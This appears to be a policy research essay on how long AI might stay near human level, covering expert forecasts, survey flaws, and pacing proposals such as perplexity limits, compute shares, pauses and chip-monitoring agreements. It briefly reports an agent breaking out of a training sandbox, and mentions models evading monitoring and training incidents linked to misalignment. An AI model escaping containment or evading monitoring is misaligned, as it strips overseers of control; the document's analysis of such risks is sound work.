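| About 1.5 years | Lifland and colleagues, in their group's estimate at full speed | Automated Coder to TED-AI |
| Under a year, with a one-in-three chance | Christiano | Late 2026 to AI that could overthrow a government |
| Up to 4 years | Patel | Late 2026 to AI as good as the best experts in every field |
| 2 to 9 years | Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill | Remote worker to AI beyond the top experts |
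| More than 8 years | Ngo | Late 2026 to superintelligence |
| About 13 years, with a 20 percent chance of about 2 | Erdil | Late 2026 to full automation, or to AI beyond every expert in the faster case |
| Decades | Narayanan and Kapoor | Useful AI to its full effects on the economy |

### What surveys have asked

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to measuring how long researchers expect AI to stay near human level. In 2022, researchers estimated how likely machines vastly better than people at all professions were to follow human-level machine intelligence within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent. The typical respondent therefore thought a takeoff of a decade or more quite likely, but the survey predates ChatGPT.

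Another question describes AI doing nearly all research and setting off a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most respondents since 2016 have given this at least about an even chance. This can be consistent with the 10 percent answer to the other question, because many copies of human-level AI could speed up technology without any one of them becoming vastly better than people.

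The wording of the question greatly affects these forecasts. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and the combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI Impacts reports a date of 2116 for every *occupation*, based on 774 responses. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, so the 69-year gap should not be read as the length of a takeoff.

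The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its LEAP panel how likely they thought slow, moderate and rapid AI scenarios were for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent, leaving about half for the moderate one.

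*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Someone certain that 23 of every 100 panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 23 percent, even if they saw no chance of AI actually reaching that level. The scenarios also describe how capable AI will be on a single date, so the answers would not show how long a takeoff would last even if the question were better worded.

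Smaller studies are useful mainly for the reasons participants give for their views. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to AI that does research by itself, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, but they also have more incentive to believe in them. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found some of them through a training program for AI safety researchers.

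METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about how AI progress might accelerate. It included only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found wide disagreement among foreign policy experts about the most advanced AI of 2035. The survey questions were about who would have such AI and how governments would control it, so the answers do not help estimate how long takeoff would last.

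### Track records

Over the past two years, most forecasters have expected AI to improve too slowly. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were very large:

- In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. It did so in September 2026.
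- The median LEAP expert expected 33 percent accuracy on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.
- Todd himself expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 94 percent by September.

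*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, described a takeoff in 2027. That was the forecasters' single most likely year, though their median dates were later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

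This record is a good reason to discount surveys from before 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about takeoff length. No forecast of takeoff length has been tested yet, and someone can be right about how soon AI masters mathematics and wrong about what happens after it automates research. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which is what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

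The recent short forecasts are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues, Patel, Cotra and Davidson all rely on METR's report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3, and if its estimate is too high, several of these forecasts will be too early. The forecasters also influenced each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's essay, an *AI 2027* author helped Patel with his, and Lifland's team used Davidson's model.

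Mowshowitz thinks people are right to move their predictions earlier but worries that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He notes that a small error in estimating how fast progress is accelerating can change the predicted dates dramatically.

The next two years will test the short forecasts much better than the long ones. If no SAR arrives by the end of 2028 and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about when research becomes automated, though the 18-month takeoff it forecasts could still happen later. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo's faster scenario would probably produce both too, so seeing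 them would do little to show who is right.

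## Whether deliberate slowing could keep AI near human level

Most of these forecasts assume that companies develop stronger AI as fast as they can. Companies could instead choose *pacing*, which means deliberately developing stronger AI more slowly than possible. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for some form of pacing in late 2026.

### The proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he said progress would still seem fast. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, he thinks slowing down could give safety researchers another year or two. He turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports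 that Amodei set out five principles for new laws and warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

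Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The proposal also limits how far AI may go *beyond* people, so it would not necessarily keep AI within the human range. It could nearly do so if the first limit were just above the best humans and developers needed ten years to meet the conditions for passing it.

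*Agreements Have a Clock* describes the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan, also called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restart it in 2040. If AI is already near human level in late 2026, it would stay there for more than 13 years under this plan, the last five at the top of the human range.

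The plan's dates may be too late. The same organization's November forecast gives a substantial chance that AI will surpass the top human experts before 2028, a year or more before the two countries would sign an agreement.

### Limiting how well models predict text

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". A model's log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, shows how far off its predictions of the next token in a text are:

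log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would score 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that progress at this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures:

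| Model or level | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take about three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

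Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- Loss ignores what models learn from reinforcement learning after pre-training. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
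- Companies could cheat at almost no cost by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
- A limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of making AI misaligned. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track the ability of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

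OpenAI's record supports Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including its first reasoning models. But a perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because it also covers gains from better pre-training algorithms.

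Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight reasoning models overall. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about half as fast, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent of the overall rate.

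If this also held for the leading companies, a permanent limit on perplexity would cut progress from 14 ECI points a year to about 7. AI would cross a 30-point human range in about four years instead of two, or in about six at the slow end of Ivanov's range. Ivanov doubts the estimate would hold exactly if companies put all their effort into other kinds of training, and that shift would probably weaken the limit. So even a permanent limit that companies followed honestly would probably not keep AI near human level for ten years.

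### Using less computing power for capability research

Pacing rules could instead limit what companies do with their chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Agreements Have a Clock*, both by the economist Li Gan, divide a company's compute among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. In Gan's scenario, these normally take 45, 50 and 5 percent of the compute, respectively.

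Capability runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. It rises at this speed:

speed of progress = productivity of research × √(share for capability research × total compute)

Research productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones because better AI does better research. Total compute doubles every six months. If half of it goes to capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate at full speed. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half only three.

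Because of the square root, cutting the share has a fairly weak effect. A company that halves the share still makes progress 71 percent as fast, and growth in its total compute makes up the difference within six months. Solving the equation for a share *x* gives:

months of takeoff = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 0.5))

If the company adds no chips after the Automated Coder, the takeoff instead lasts 31.7 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 0.5) months.

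| Share for capability research | Compute doubles every six months | No new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 32 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 45 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 8.3 years |
| 0.5% | 4.3 years | 26 years |

The 5 percent row matches one of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing, which would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for other work. This limit would less than double the length of takeoff if companies kept adding chips at this rate. For takeoff to last ten years, the share would have to be about 0.00016 percent of a company's compute, which no inspector could realistically enforce. If companies added no chips, 3.5 percent would be enough.

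These figures depend on the square root, which is an assumption. If research depended more heavily on compute, cutting the share would slow it more. The equation also doesn't separately account for ideas that need hardly any compute.

The AI Futures Project lists three other options. Governments could pause capability research and give all the compute to customers, bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, or cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1 percent a month.

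Gan asks whether development under a similar monthly cap could meet a deadline. If the leading country stopped completely, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline is 30 months, 12 more than development would take at full speed. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all of a company's compute, so the work takes at least 17 months. The work would meet the deadline if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

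To meet both conditions, a company could spend up to a year entirely on safety research and then develop AI on the same schedule it would have followed at full speed. By then it would have four times as much compute, so it could keep to that schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. If the rest of the compute went to safety research, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers would receive no service for the first two years but would lose only 13 percent of the service's value over five years.

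The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how much depends on that number. It describes a takeoff of at most two and a half years. A ten-year takeoff would give the rival far more time than it needs to catch up.

### How a pause can make later progress more abrupt

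When a company pauses capability research, it keeps its chips and may continue to buy more. It then reaches each later level of ability with more compute than it would have had without the pause.

At Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, the world would have about 36 times as much AI computing power after a three-year pause:

3.3 × 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 36

The first training run after the pause could then be 36 times as large as the last one before it. At the late-2026 pace, effective compute takes about 11 months to grow that much. If algorithms also improved just twofold a year during the pause, companies could increase effective compute almost 300-fold in a single model, equal to about 17 months of progress at that pace.

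The extra chips would also speed up the research that follows. This table applies Gan's equation to a three-year pause at the Automated Coder, with compute growing at Epoch AI's rate whenever companies are allowed to add chips:

| Policy | Compute at the restart | Automated Coder to TED-AI, excluding the pause | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | | 19 months | |
| Pause, with chips still growing | 36× | 5 months | 22 months |
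| Pause, with no new chips | 1× | 19 months | 36 months |
| Pause, with chips still growing and a much smaller research share afterward | 36× | 19 months | 36 months |

A three-year pause that does not restrict chips would delay TED-AI by less than two years, and afterward AI would make the same progress in about a quarter of the time. People would have longer to prepare but much less time to react once progress resumed. Companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to develop stronger models, which would make the later speedup smaller.

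Governments could avoid this by limiting chips during the pause, but customers would then have only the existing supply. The last row of the table shows another way, in which companies use only 1.4 percent of their compute for capability research after the pause and takeoff takes as long as before. That works only if the rules stay in force after the restart, when every company has the most to gain from breaking them.

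Supporters of a pause can reply that safety research continues while capability research stops. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at its usual 5 percent share cuts the danger at every later level of ability to 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Three years would cut it to between 4 and 5 percent. Later progress could then be faster and still much safer.

This reply assumes that what researchers learn from today's AI will still apply to much stronger AI. Gan also assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how much ability rises, not on how quickly. Someone who fears sudden progress mainly because institutions could not react in time would reject that assumption. A pause also carries a risk, since existing models could cause a catastrophe while people study them.

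### Keeping countries in an agreement

A country that slows down alone could soon lose its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a rival that starts six months behind and at first gets about 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. The rival has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so it takes about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Restraint by one country can make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a monthly cap on risk lowers the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. The cap slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, when AI is very capable and the leader's rival can catch up.

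If both countries pause, each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. Under the plan for 2040, each side would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. This would work only if a country that discovered cheating still had time to respond.

As compute grows, the time a cheating country would need to reach the leader's level falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. Both countries therefore have to pay for closer and closer monitoring, until it costs more than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months.

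| Change to the example | How long both countries have reason to cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both do matching safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never agree |

The pause in the 2040 plan would last 60 months, almost twice as long as the best of these cases. More equal rivals would have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

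Gan based these results on assumed costs and benefits, so they do not predict when a real agreement would collapse. But the basic problem would remain under many other assumptions, because a growing stock of chips makes cheating faster and leaves less time to respond. If both countries also stopped adding chips, the time to respond would no longer shrink for this reason.

### What ten years would take

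To hold AI near human level, governments would have to know where that level is. They could not tell from perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and the scores also depend on how a company divides text into tokens and which text it uses for the test. Regulators would need to test finished models on many kinds of work and keep replacing the tests as AI mastered them. AI's uneven abilities would also make it harder to decide where to set the limit, because a limit based on its strongest skill would stop development much earlier than one based on its weakest.

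Every developer and country capable of building stronger AI would also have to take part in a slowdown, including those that become capable during the decade. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead. A deal between the United States and China might be enough in 2029, but other countries could probably reach the same level after several years of cheaper chips and better published methods.

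Software research is the hardest part to control. Data centers are much easier for inspectors to find than better algorithms, which researchers could discover while working on safety or on cheaper service for customers. Even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing, AI that does its own research might still improve software very quickly. Keeping AI near human level for ten years would therefore require rules about what AI may do inside AI companies, as well as limits on training runs. Tracking how much AI speeds up research, as Kaplan suggests, would help regulators notice a violation, but only if companies reported the speedup honestly or let inspectors in.

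American politics makes even a short pause uncertain. Stanton reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and may pass a bill, though the White House might oppose it.

### Whether people should try

Much of the argument for keeping AI near human level for a long time concerns what would happen afterward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, argues that nobody has a good plan even for superintelligence that does what people want, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build it without one. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. If people need ten years to work out how to keep control, companies could still run millions of copies of AI near human level in the meantime and get a great deal of useful work from them.

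Holding AI near human level would also have large drawbacks. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Human-level AI might find many of those cures, but probably more slowly than superintelligence would. Amodei also worries that if careful developers don't build powerful AI, authoritarian governments will.

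*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Karpf agrees that racing for profit is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race while it prepares to sell shares to the public. A limit designed by the leading company could protect its lead. But companies have sometimes slowed down even when it hurt them competitively. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models after an agent broke out of a training sandbox. According to Constantin, OpenAI says the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

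A failed attempt to slow AI could be worse than no attempt. If a pause collapsed after three years and nobody had limited chips, each country would have a large stock of unused computing power and a reason to use it before its rivals did. Safety research during the pause might still have made AI much safer, but nobody knows how much three years of it would help. Limiting chips from the start would reduce the damage from a collapse and make the agreement less likely to collapse. But such an agreement would be harder to negotiate, because countries and companies would have to give up computing power they could use for many other things.
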